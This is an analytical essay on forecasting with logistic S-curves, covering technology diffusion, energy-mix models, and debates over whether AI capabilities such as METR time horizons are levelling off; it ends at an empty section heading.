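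A good fit can be weak evidence of a curve's ceiling, as the two curves at the start of this section show. Over the first ten years, the curve with the wrong ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate of 0.284 accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in the true values. Two series that both rise steeply will nearly always agree this closely, so the IIASA group's 300 good fits were less impressive than they looked. Adding constants to the curve improves the fit further, because the curve can then follow the noise as well as the trend.

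Meade and Islam (1995) ran a better test, a backcast, in *Forecasting with growth curves*. They fitted 17 kinds of growth curve to 20 years of data from each of 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries, then scored the forecasts for the next 10 or 11 years. The best were the plain logistic, the Gompertz, and the "local" logistic, which starts its forecast from the latest data point. These three did significantly better than more elaborate curves, including Bewley and Fiebig's flexible logistic.

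Bewley and Griffiths (2003), in *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market*, reached a different conclusion. They objected that telephone prices had fallen and new services had appeared during the period, and that the telephone data had no clear S-shape. Music CDs seemed a cleaner case, since relative prices had changed little and no rival format had appeared. They compared 12 models on CDs' share of recorded music sales in 12 countries, with data ending in 1990, 1993 or 1996. A version of the flexible logistic did best for all three periods, but estimated ceilings could be "extremely sensitive to model choice", and some models could produce a ceiling above 100 percent of the market. By 1996 the ceiling was fairly easy to estimate because most of the growth was over. No fitted ceiling could have predicted that downloads and streaming would later take most of the market from CDs.

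The disagreement between the two contests suggests that no curve is best in general, and further work by Meade and Islam supports this. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they divided 29 models into three classes by when growth is fastest and tested them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, and averaged forecasts from several models tended to be more accurate than those of the individual models. In a 2001 review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, they concluded that simpler models usually forecast better, and advised forecasters to check how well a model predicts the next few years before trusting it with later ones.

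Wagenvoort's backcasts suggest a compromise between simple and flexible curves. He forecast 68 technologies from the point where each had reached 5 percent of its eventual level. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β fixed at 2/3 beat the logistic at every forecast horizon. The Gompertz curve did slightly better at short horizons, but its longer-range forecasts were systematically too low. This is consistent with the enormous Gompertz ceiling in the table because Wagenvoort combined the data with prior assumptions about growth rates. Fixing β for all technologies avoided estimating an extra constant from each short series. However, he chose 2/3 using the full histories of the same technologies, so part of the advantage may come from hindsight.

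Typical errors in these forecasts were smaller than a factor of two, which is good for forecasts that sometimes reach many decades ahead. But the range for an individual technology can be very wide. Wagenvoort's 90 percent interval puts solar power at 0.3 to 14 percent of its eventual level, or a ceiling about 7 to 330 times its present output. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and its interval is much narrower, with a ceiling about 1.6 to 8 times its present output.

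Most of these tests compared S-curves with other S-curves, so they can show which S-curve forecasts best, but not whether a forecaster would do better without one. For the world's energy shares, assuming no change gave much more accurate forecasts than the logistic curves did.

### Missing failures

Collections of S-curves mostly cover technologies that spread widely. According to *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations diffuse, a realistic history of innovations "would consist mostly of nonstarters". Wagenvoort included only technologies that had passed 80 percent of their estimated ceiling, because he needed complete curves to know the true ceilings. He acknowledges that the sample favors successes. He also removed years of decline and took out some outliers by hand.

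Studying only successful products makes early growth look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 products each win 5 percent of their market, and 30 go on to take nearly all of it while 70 stall and disappear. A researcher who studies only the 30 will find that every product with a 5 percent share went on to dominate, but the correct chance for a new product at that share is 30 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion, because few people keep records of products that stalled.

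Selection can also make diffusion seem to accelerate when it has not. Newer technologies in Wagenvoort's sample spread faster than older ones, with speed rising roughly exponentially over time. But a technology that first appeared in 1990 could enter the sample only if its spread was nearly complete about 35 years later, while one from 1850 had more than a century and a half. Slow recent technologies are therefore missing from the sample. The trend may still be real, since the oldest technologies could also have spread quickly and mostly did not. Wagenvoort based his prior assumptions about growth rates on the same sample, so any distortion carries over into his forecasts for new technologies.

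## Logistic curves in energy research since the 1990s

After the 1990s few energy researchers still claimed that the world's fuel mix changed on a fixed schedule of its own, but many kept using the logistic curve for narrower purposes. Some measured how fast technologies had spread in completed cases and compared plans for the future with those speeds. Others added costs to the market-share equation so that the slopes could change, or fitted curves to wind and solar power country by country. Modis continued to forecast the whole energy mix much as Marchetti had, with a new set of competing energy sources.

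### Checking scenarios against past growth

Climate researchers write scenarios in which low-carbon technologies grow fast enough to limit global warming. Grübler and Charlie Wilson, a British energy researcher, used the old curves to check whether any technology had ever grown that fast. In a study of how power stations and other energy technologies had grown, Wilson found that industries usually spent years building many small units before they moved to large ones, and that most of the growth came afterward.

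In 2013 Wilson, Grübler and three colleagues fitted logistic curves to the cumulative capacity of a range of energy technologies. For each, they recorded the takeover time and the ceiling, adjusted for the size of the energy system at the time. Technologies with higher ceilings took longer to reach them, and the relationship was regular enough to use as a benchmark. They then measured the power technologies in scenarios from two climate models in the same way.

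Wilson and his colleagues were surprised to find that low-carbon technologies in the scenarios grew less over a given length of time than past technologies had. They warned that they had few data points, and suggested that the models might have conservative assumptions built in. Two years later, Mariësse van Sluisveld and colleagues found that in scenarios that limit warming to 2°C, absolute growth reached unprecedented levels before the middle of the century, but growth relative to the size of the whole system stayed broadly within the historical range.

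This use of the curve avoids the worst problem with unfinished data because the ceilings mostly come from technologies that have stopped growing. It still relies on technologies that succeeded, so it can show that a given speed is possible but not how likely a new technology is to reach it.

### Costs inside the share equation

Marchetti read each fuel's slope off the historical record and kept it fixed. Mercure (2012), in *FTT:Power*, presented a model of the world's electricity industry in which the slopes depend on costs. (FTT stands for Future Technology Transformations.) If S_i is the share of generating capacity held by technology i, then

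dS_i/dt = Σ_j S_i S_j (A_ij F_ij − A_ji F_ji)

The sum runs over all competing technologies j. F_ij is the fraction of investors who would choose i over j, and F_ij and F_ji add to 1. A_ij measures how quickly i can replace j. It is larger when plants of type j wear out sooner and when the industry that builds type i can expand faster.

With only two technologies the equation becomes df/dt = a f(1 − f), which is Fisher and Pry's equation again, with the slope

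a = A₁₂F₁₂ − A₂₁F₂₁

If both A's are 0.2 a year and 90 percent of investors prefer the new technology, the slope is 0.16 and the takeover time is 27 years. If only 60 percent prefer it, the slope is 0.04 and the takeover time is 110 years. If the preference drops to 40 percent, the slope turns negative and the new technology loses ground. Marchetti's rules did not allow a declining fuel to recover, so they could not have produced the return of coal in the 1980s. Mercure's equation can produce such a return if the price of oil rises enough.

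Investors don't all choose the cheapest technology, because land, power lines and fuel cost different amounts in different places. Mercure therefore gives each technology a spread of costs and calculates F_ij from how much the spreads of technologies i and j overlap. He also lets costs fall as an industry gains experience. If every doubling of the total ever built cuts the cost by 20 percent, a new technology that grows from 1 unit to 64 doubles six times, and its cost falls by about 74 percent. Adding the same 63 units to an old technology with 1,000 units already built cuts its cost by about 2 percent. An early subsidy can therefore increase sales of a new technology, which lowers its cost and increases sales further. In a simplified run that treated the world as a single region, a constant carbon price left the mix of power stations almost unchanged, while a rising price led to a series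 of transitions.

Mercure's companion paper, *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012), explains where the A's come from. A fleet of plants with a lifetime of 40 years loses about one-fortieth of its units each year, and only those units can be replaced unless owners scrap plants early. The speed of a transition therefore depends on both the old technology and the new one. Solar power, for example, may replace old coal plants quickly and newer gas plants slowly. Mercure argued that Marchetti and Nakicenovic's equations hold only when technologies replace each other one pair at a time.

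Mercure also wrote that, to his knowledge, no earlier theory could predict these timescales. In 1977, Peterka had derived a slope from costs, but he had to assume that each industry paid for its own expansion. Mercure replaced that assumption with plant lifetimes and building rates, which engineers can estimate separately.

The more common kind of climate-economy model uses a formula in which a 1 percent change in the relative price of two energy sources changes their relative use by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 2, going from equal use of clean and fossil energy to 99 units of clean energy for each unit of fossil energy requires a tenfold change in relative price. Models with this formula therefore need a carbon price that keeps climbing for the rest of the century. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016), in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, call this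 climb an artifact of the formula and say that it does not match the S-curves in the historical record. In Mercure's model, by comparison, a steady cost advantage is enough for a technology to take nearly the whole market.

They have a point about the formula, but the climb may be partly real. Some uses of fossil fuel, such as long-distance flight, are much harder to replace than others, and assuming that every substitution runs to completion is the mistake Fisher and Pry made about rubber. FTT also lacks the main convenience of Marchetti's method, because a modeler has to supply future fuel prices, learning rates and government policies to forecast with it.

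### National growth curves for wind and solar power

Another group kept the curve and avoided both costs and ceilings. Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell, Vadim Vinichenko and their colleagues, some of whom have worked at IIASA, fit logistic curves to the share of each country's electricity that comes from wind or solar power. They mainly want to know the fastest growth a country reaches, at the midpoint of its curve. For a curve with slope k and ceiling L it is

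G = kL/4

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 percent and a slope of 0.3 has the same peak growth rate, 1.5 percentage points a year, as one with a ceiling of 30 percent and a slope of 0.2. Data from around the midpoint can therefore determine the peak growth rate fairly well while leaving the ceiling uncertain.

In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) measured the fastest growth reached in countries where growth had already stopped accelerating. At their peak, these countries typically added onshore wind power worth 0.8 percent of their electricity supply each year (interquartile range 0.6 to 1.1 percent) and solar power worth 0.6 percent (0.4 to 0.9 percent). In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, the world adds more than 1.3 percent of its electricity supply a year from wind and more than 1.4 percent from solar. In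 a quarter of them, it adds more than 3.3 percent from solar.

Countries that started later went through the stages of growth faster but did not reach higher peaks. In the Chalmers University press release *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp concluded that there might be natural limits to how fast wind and solar power can expand.

Solar power growth has since far exceeded those rates. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the world generated 2,778 terawatt-hours from solar power in 2025, 636 more than the year before. The increase equals about 2 percent of the world's electricity, more than three times the typical national peak in the 2021 study. The average annual increase from 2022 to 2025 was about 1.5 percent of 2025 supply. Wind power grew by 8.2 percent in 2025, an increase equal to about 0.6 percent of the world's electricity.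 The idea of a natural limit fits wind power so far, but the proposed limit was too low for solar power.

Part of the explanation is that a country's first peak need not be its last. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) reported that growth often comes in pulses. A government changes a subsidy or a rule, growth slows for some years, and then another change restarts it. In China, Australia, Greece and the Netherlands, wind or solar power grew faster after the first peak than before it. A logistic curve fitted during the lull will show growth as nearly finished. Nakicenovic's forecast for air traffic went wrong in the same way.

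They also dated the start of steady growth in each country. They found that a technology's progress before that point is too erratic to be worth fitting. Steady growth typically began when onshore wind supplied 0.8 percent of a country's electricity or solar supplied 1 percent. By 2023 it had begun in 63 countries for wind and 90 for solar.

### A test on data from 2015

Jakhmola and colleagues built a forecasting model, PROLONG, on these findings. It works as follows:

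1. Simulate 13,000 imaginary worlds for each technology. Each world has 150 countries that start at different times and follow a logistic curve with either one pulse or two.
2. Cut the imaginary national records off at various dates, and fit logistic curves to what is left.
3. Train a machine-learning program to predict the world's growth rate from the early national curves.
4. Give the program the real national curves, and read off a range of forecasts for the world.

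They tested it by hiding all data after 2015 and forecasting the share of the world's electricity in 2023. For comparison, they used the same data to fit two simpler curves to the world total, a single logistic and a single exponential.

| Forecast made with data to 2015 | Onshore wind in 2023 (percent) | Solar in 2023 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 5 | 1.5 |
| Exponential curve | 13 | 12 |
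| PROLONG, middle forecast | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Actual | 7 | 5.3 |

The logistic curve forecast that solar power's share of the world's electricity, about 1 percent in 2015, would rise by only half a percentage point in eight years. The share actually grew about fivefold. The exponential curve forecast more than twice solar's actual share. PROLONG's forecast was much closer than either, and Jakhmola and colleagues report that PROLONG also did better than both curves for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. Its backcasts for wind and solar matched the actual figures more closely than the projections the IEA published in the same years.

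The test is good by the standards of this field, but it was not entirely blind. PROLONG was developed after the events it predicts, and its designers included two-pulse curves because they had seen such pulses in past data. They also tried versions with one pulse, two pulses or a mixture, and kept whichever gave the best backcast for each technology. A much simpler method would have come fairly close. The geometric mean of the logistic and exponential forecasts is 8.1 percent for wind and 4.2 percent for solar. Two results are too few to tell whether that was luck, but they agree with Meade and Islam's finding that averages of several curves tend to beat the individual curves.

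Jewell introduced the work, in Chalmers' *Computational "time machine" shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, by saying that "it's long been a joke how bad technology forecasts are". The new model gives probabilities with its forecasts. Its middle forecast for 2030 is that onshore wind will supply 13.4 percent of the world's electricity and solar 12.3 percent. For 2050 it forecasts 26 percent for wind and 21 percent for solar, with a 90 percent chance that solar's share will be between 10 and 47 percent. The model gives about a one in twenty chance that the world will meet governments' pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030.

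To get from their 2023 shares to the middle forecasts for 2030, wind would need to gain about 0.9 percentage points a year and solar about 1 point. In 2025, by the figures in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), solar reached 8.7 percent of the world's electricity, up about 1.8 points in a year, and all wind power reached 8.4 percent, up about 0.4. Solar therefore gained share nearly twice as fast as the middle forecast requires, and wind less than half as fast. Five more years like 2025 would put solar near 18 percent in 2030, at the top of the model's range.

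One year is a short test, and Jakhmola and colleagues say that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually more accurate for the next five years. They are also unsure whether China's recent record growth in solar power will last. But in the curve behind their middle forecast, growth peaks at only about 1.15 points a year, a rate the world has already exceeded.

Long-run forecasts for solar power still differ greatly depending on the method used. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), which applies logistic growth to power generation, recommends tracking the ratio of a technology's share to the share of everything else, the logarithm of which gives the logit line. Solar's share went from about 1.1 percent in 2015 to 8.7 percent in 2025, a logit slope of 0.22 a year. Extending that line, as Fisher and Pry did, puts solar at half of the world's electricity by about 2036.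 A 2023 study by Femke Nijsse, Mercure and others, which used FTT, projected that solar would supply more than half by 2050 without any new climate policies. PROLONG's middle forecast for 2050 is 21 percent.

The three forecasts differ in their assumptions about what happens after the first tenth of the market. The logit line assumes that growth gets no harder. FTT projects growth from falling costs, with some limits on how much variable power a grid can take. PROLONG assumes that the rest of the world will meet the kinds of resistance that slowed the early countries. Cheap batteries favor the higher forecasts because they let solar power serve evening demand, which it could not otherwise do.

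### Modis's five competitors

Modis's forecast, made with data up to 2020, is the closest thing to a direct successor to Marchetti's chart. He divided the world's energy into five competitors: coal and oil together, natural gas, nuclear power, hydropower, and other renewables. On a logit chart, the share of coal and oil falls along a roughly straight line, gas rises slowly, and hydropower and nuclear power hardly change. Other renewables make up the rest. He forecast that in 2050 coal and oil would supply 30 percent of the world's energy, gas 31, other renewables 28, hydropower 7, and nuclear power 4.

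He then repeated the exercise within each group. Among the renewables, solar would overtake wind after 2024 and supply more than 90 percent of the group's energy by 2050, or 26 percent of the world's energy. In the other group, oil and coal would keep nearly equal shares. He estimated total energy use with his single logistic curve, which gives 620 exajoules in 2025.

Modis's forecasts for 2025 can now be checked. The latest edition of the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* gives a total of 600 exajoules for that year, which looks close to what he predicted, but it uses a newer method of counting hydro, wind and solar electricity than his data did. The last two columns below convert to the older method by multiplying electricity from these sources and from nuclear plants by about 2.4. The figure for renewables could be off by two exajoules either way, because the two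 methods may treat biomass differently.

| Source | Forecast for 2025 (exajoules) | Forecast share (percent) | Actual, older count (exajoules) | Actual share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 332 | 54 | 367 | 57 |
| Natural gas | 160 | 26 | 151 | 23 |
| Nuclear | 27 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| Hydropower | 42 | 7 | 39 | 6 |
| Other renewables | 59 | 10 | about 62 | 10 |
| Total | 620 | | about 644 | |

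Modis's forecast for renewables was excellent, but his largest miss was on coal and oil. He expected their combined use to fall from 337 exajoules in 2022 to 332 in 2025, but the world burned record amounts of both in 2025. Oil use was 201 exajoules against a forecast of 175. His data ended in the pandemic year, when people traveled less, which probably lowered his oil forecast. Total energy use was about 4 percent above his forecast and above his 90 percent range of 602 to 631 exajoules.

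Modis's curves predicted the 2025 shares about as accurately overall as assuming no change from 2020. In 2020, coal and oil together had about 58 percent, gas 25, hydropower 7, renewables 6 and nuclear power 4. Using these shares as the forecast for 2025 gives an average error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for the curves, which were more accurate for renewables but less accurate for fossil fuels.

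His best result concerned solar and wind. He forecast 26 exajoules for solar in 2025 and 24 for wind, and on the older count the actual figures were about 24 and 23. Solar overtook wind in 2025, the first full year after the date he had forecast. Solar output was about a fifth of wind output in 2012 and a little over half in 2020. At that growth rate, the two would be equal in about 2025. This is Fisher and Pry's rule in its simplest form, and it worked over five years for two technologies that supply electricity to the same grids.

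### Whether regrouping is legitimate

The success with solar and wind suggests that a forecaster may reasonably combine energy sources that compete directly, because a smooth ratio between them has an obvious meaning. Coal and oil mostly don't compete, now that power stations burn little oil. Modis combined them because both pollute, which is a sensible reason to expect both to decline eventually. But a law against coal plants doesn't affect demand for diesel, so one line for both fuels can hide two quite different histories.

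Modis fitted a straight line to the share of coal and oil from 2012 to 2020, when it fell from about 63 to 58 percent. In that part of the logit scale, almost any steady change looks straight. If the share had fallen by the same number of percentage points every year, its midpoint would lie only about 0.001 units off the logit line. The fit therefore can't distinguish a logistic decline from a linear one, although the two diverge later.

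Modis also changed the rule for assigning the remaining market share. He gave it to renewables, the youngest technology, whereas Marchetti and Nakicenovic gave it to the oldest technology still growing, which would be gas. His 28 percent for renewables in 2050 is therefore 100 minus the four other projected shares. If coal and oil keep declining as slowly as they have since 2020, renewables will get much less than that unless gas loses share.

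Modis's own earlier version is the clearest reason for caution. In it he wrote that grouping gas with hydropower validated the substitution model well into the 21st century, and he made the same claim for the new grouping. He grouped coal with oil in both versions, yet he forecast that they would supply 56 percent of the world's energy in 2050 in the first and 30 percent in the second. For 2025 he forecast 61 percent and then 54 percent, and the actual figure was 57 percent, about halfway between them.

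Regrouping is a legitimate way to describe data, and sometimes it corrects a real mistake, as when Marchetti included wood. As a forecasting method, it needs a stricter test. For example, a forecaster could choose the groups using data up to 2005, then compare the extended lines with the next fifteen years before publishing anything about 2050. Jakhmola and colleagues did something similar for wind and solar power. Modis fitted his lines to all the recent data he had, so the years since 2020 are the first real test of his groups.

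## S-curve arguments about AI progress

Theodore Modis, a physicist by training, brought the logistic school into the debate about AI. He took his substitution model from Fisher and Pry and his picture of competing fuels from Marchetti and Nakicenovic. Since 2002 he has used S-curves to argue that technological change will slow down rather than accelerate indefinitely. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania made a narrower version of the argument by fitting a logistic curve to measurements of AI systems. One AI model had already passed the curve's ceiling when their paper came out. A few measurements of market share, which is closer to what Marchetti studied, now exist for AI.

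### Modis against the singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the exponential growth of computing power to about 2045, by which time he expected machine intelligence to transform human life, an event he called the singularity. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth follows the logistic curve. Kurzweil accepted that his curves would eventually bend, but thought this would happen too late to matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces almost the whole rivalry to whether human progress is exponential or only in the middle of an S-curve. The disagreement is about the ceiling, K, of a quantity that has not yet slowed.

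Modis tried to settle the question with Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. He pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage every year and the point where it seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the graph. He redefined the knee as roughly the moment when people first notice an explosion, and estimated that world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip had been at between 3 and 28 percent of their ceilings at that moment. A quantity at its knee could therefore grow about thirtyfold at most, which he rounded up to a hundredfold. Kurzweil's trend reached 6 × 10^23 operations a second in 2045. Modis concluded that computing power would level off below 10^25 (his factor of 100 actually allows 6 × 10^25), whereas Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond.

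Six years later Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, narrowed the range to between 7 and 13 percent, which leaves only seven- to fourteenfold growth. He used the same three cases but moved the knees. Oil's went from 10 percent to 7, and the transistors' went from 3 percent to 12.5 because Gordon Moore of Intel now expected three more doublings instead of five. The upper end has some mathematical basis, since when a logistic curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent higher, and Modis thought most people would see the difference. For the lower end he compared technologies with seedlings, which are at risk from rabbits until the plants reach about a tenth of their final height. He reasoned that a process at less than 10 percent of its potential can't have a serious impact on society. But a technology with a very high ceiling could change society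 at a thousandth of that ceiling, so the argument works only if the ceiling is low, which is what it is meant to prove.

The 2012 chapter also contains forecasts that we can now check.

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Americans using the internet | No more than 72 percent | Over 90 percent |
| Internet users in the European Union | Not much above 67 percent | Over 90 percent |
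| Internet users in the rest of the world | 33 percent after ten years | About 60 percent by 2022 |
| Transistors on a chip | Less than eight times the level of the time, or about 25 billion | 57 billion on Apple's M1 Max in 2021 |
| American economic output | Growth slows steadily from 2013 | About 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.8 percent in the previous decade |
| AIDS deaths in the United States | Peak of 2.3 percent of all deaths in the late 1990s | Peak of a little over 2 percent in the mid-1990s |

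The AIDS forecast was a success, since many people in the 1980s expected far worse. Modis made it with data up to 1988, when AIDS already caused roughly 1 percent of deaths and the curve was close to its midpoint. In the other five cases, growth passed the forecast limit or failed to slow.

Modis's own population curves show how much the ceiling of an S-curve can depend on the choice of data. Using the years since 1900, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he used estimates going back to the time of Christ, the ceiling was nearly 200 times higher, at 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He attached an uncertainty of up to 75 percent to the larger number, and noted that Marchetti had once calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion. Modis has also fitted a logistic curve to the spacing of great milestones in human history. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of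 Artificial Intelligence*, reports that this curve led him to expect the next milestone by 2033, but he now counts AI as that milestone, dates it to 2023 and expects another around 2050.

### A logistic curve for AI time horizons

The most explicit recent claim that AI is leveling off uses data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR pays software engineers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then runs AI models on the same tasks. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. For each model METR fits the equation

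ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(ln h − ln t)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50 percent. The left side is the same logit that Fisher and Pry used, but here it runs along a scale of task lengths instead of years. METR then plots each h against the model's release date. In its original study, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

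Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had also fitted a logistic curve and put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and her co-authors put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, so growth would already be slowing. But they called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

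They also offered an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. In their second model, a system's ability is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model learns from its initial training on large amounts of text. "Reasoning" is the ability to work through a problem in steps, which developers began to train directly in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the midpoints at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base ability began to flatten, and progress will stop without another breakthrough on the same scale.

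The paper doesn't state the single curve's ceiling, but its midpoint date allows a rough estimate. The leading models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, so the ceiling, which is twice the midpoint value, would be a little over three hours. METR measured a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

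Part of the gap comes from a change in the tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, separates the original version, which ended in November 2025, from the current one, which has more tasks. The change raised GPT-5's horizon from a little over two hours to about three and a half. If it inflated the figure for Opus 4.6 by as much, the old version would have given nearly eight hours, still more than twice the ceiling.

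METR's original trend also proved too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives a time horizon of about three and a half hours in February 2026, compared with about three on the logistic curve. Unlike a logistic curve, which can't rise above its ceiling, an exponential can still catch up with a fast-growing quantity. The two-part model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, so its forecasts for early 2026 were also too low.

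### Why the curve fitted so well

The single logistic curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on the horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks, because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and her co-authors fitted their curves to the horizons themselves. Giving GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four adds 16 to the squared error, while a 10 percent miss on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and doubling or halving the horizons of 2019 to 2023 would not change it much. The paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair, and that it tested the curves on the same data it used to fit them.

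Coal is measured in tons and roads in miles, but AI ability has no natural unit, and changing the unit changes the shape of the curve. If horizons in hours follow a logistic curve, their logarithms have no inflection point, and their growth slows from the beginning. Horizons that double at a steady rate grow exponentially in hours but linearly in logarithms. Whether AI "has passed its inflection point" therefore depends on how it is measured.

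Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

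This finding weakens the case for a plateau. Leading models took nearly two years to go from a horizon of about 4 minutes, with GPT-4 in 2023, to around 40 minutes at the end of 2024, and that growth was mostly on the easier part of the scale. They then went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, on the harder part. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, which they describe as entirely empirical. They caution that about 29 percent of the tasks have no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

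### Tests that run out

Many people conclude that AI is leveling off from a different kind of graph, in which scores on a well-known test climb steeply and then flatten below 100 percent. Scores that can't exceed 100 percent must eventually flatten, whatever happens to ability. If all the questions on a test were equally hard and a model's odds of answering correctly tripled every year, its score would still flatten as it approached 100 percent.

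| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score (percent) | Gain in the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | 4 | |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90 | 15 |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96 | 6 |

A benchmark score can follow a logistic curve, with its fastest gains in the middle, even if models improve at a constant rate, because the score cannot exceed 100 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. The practical limit is lower, because people who rechecked the questions in 2024 found errors in about 6 percent of them, and a perfect model would lose marks where the answer key is wrong.

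Ge and her co-authors make the same point about scores. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid the problem, since a length of time has no upper limit, but its set of tasks does have one. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs tasks the model fails to measure it. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. METR has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and a flat stretch in the chart after that point could simply mean that METR had run out of hard tasks.

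METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the new version includes much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

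Those results suggest a better reason for doubt than the fitted curve. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. AI could therefore keep improving exponentially on checkable tasks but much more slowly on the rest.

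*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, makes this case with data from inside the companies. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because they have to be graded automatically. In OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI for research, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by extensions of METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Naam says the gap is widening. This is the best current evidence that the charts overstate AI's usefulness, although slow growth doesn't imply a ceiling. Staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, so if they hand over messier work as models improve, the recorded success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

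### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil answered the S-curve argument by saying that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Ge and her co-authors prove a mathematical version of this. They multiply several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints and show that the product grows roughly exponentially until it passes the last midpoint, then flattens. If each new technique makes models ten times better over two years, and a new one always arrives as the old one runs out, ability grows tenfold every two years without limit. The dispute is then about whether new techniques will keep arriving, and Ge and her co-authors leave that question to experts in the field. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's model similarly could not predict a new energy source.

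The simplified version in their proof also predicts that the product's relative growth can only slow down, but METR's horizons have sped up. In that version, the curves' growth rates add up while all the curves are in their early stages, and each curve drops out of the sum as it passes its midpoint. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, which shortens the doubling time from nearly eight months to under four. The fitted two-part model can represent a speed-up because reasoning adds to ability only once it exists, but the speed-up then depends entirely on when the new technique arrives.

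In reply to Kurzweil, Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but thinks a slow period about as long as the fast one separates them. He also thinks the whole series follows a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He applied the rule of alternating fast and slow periods to the internet and expected a decade of slow growth after a decade of fast growth, but the number of users outside the United States and Europe roughly tripled in that second decade. For AI, the dates in Ge and her co-authors' paper allow no slow period between curves, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model ten weeks before the midpoint they estimate for base ability.

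### Power, chips and computing time

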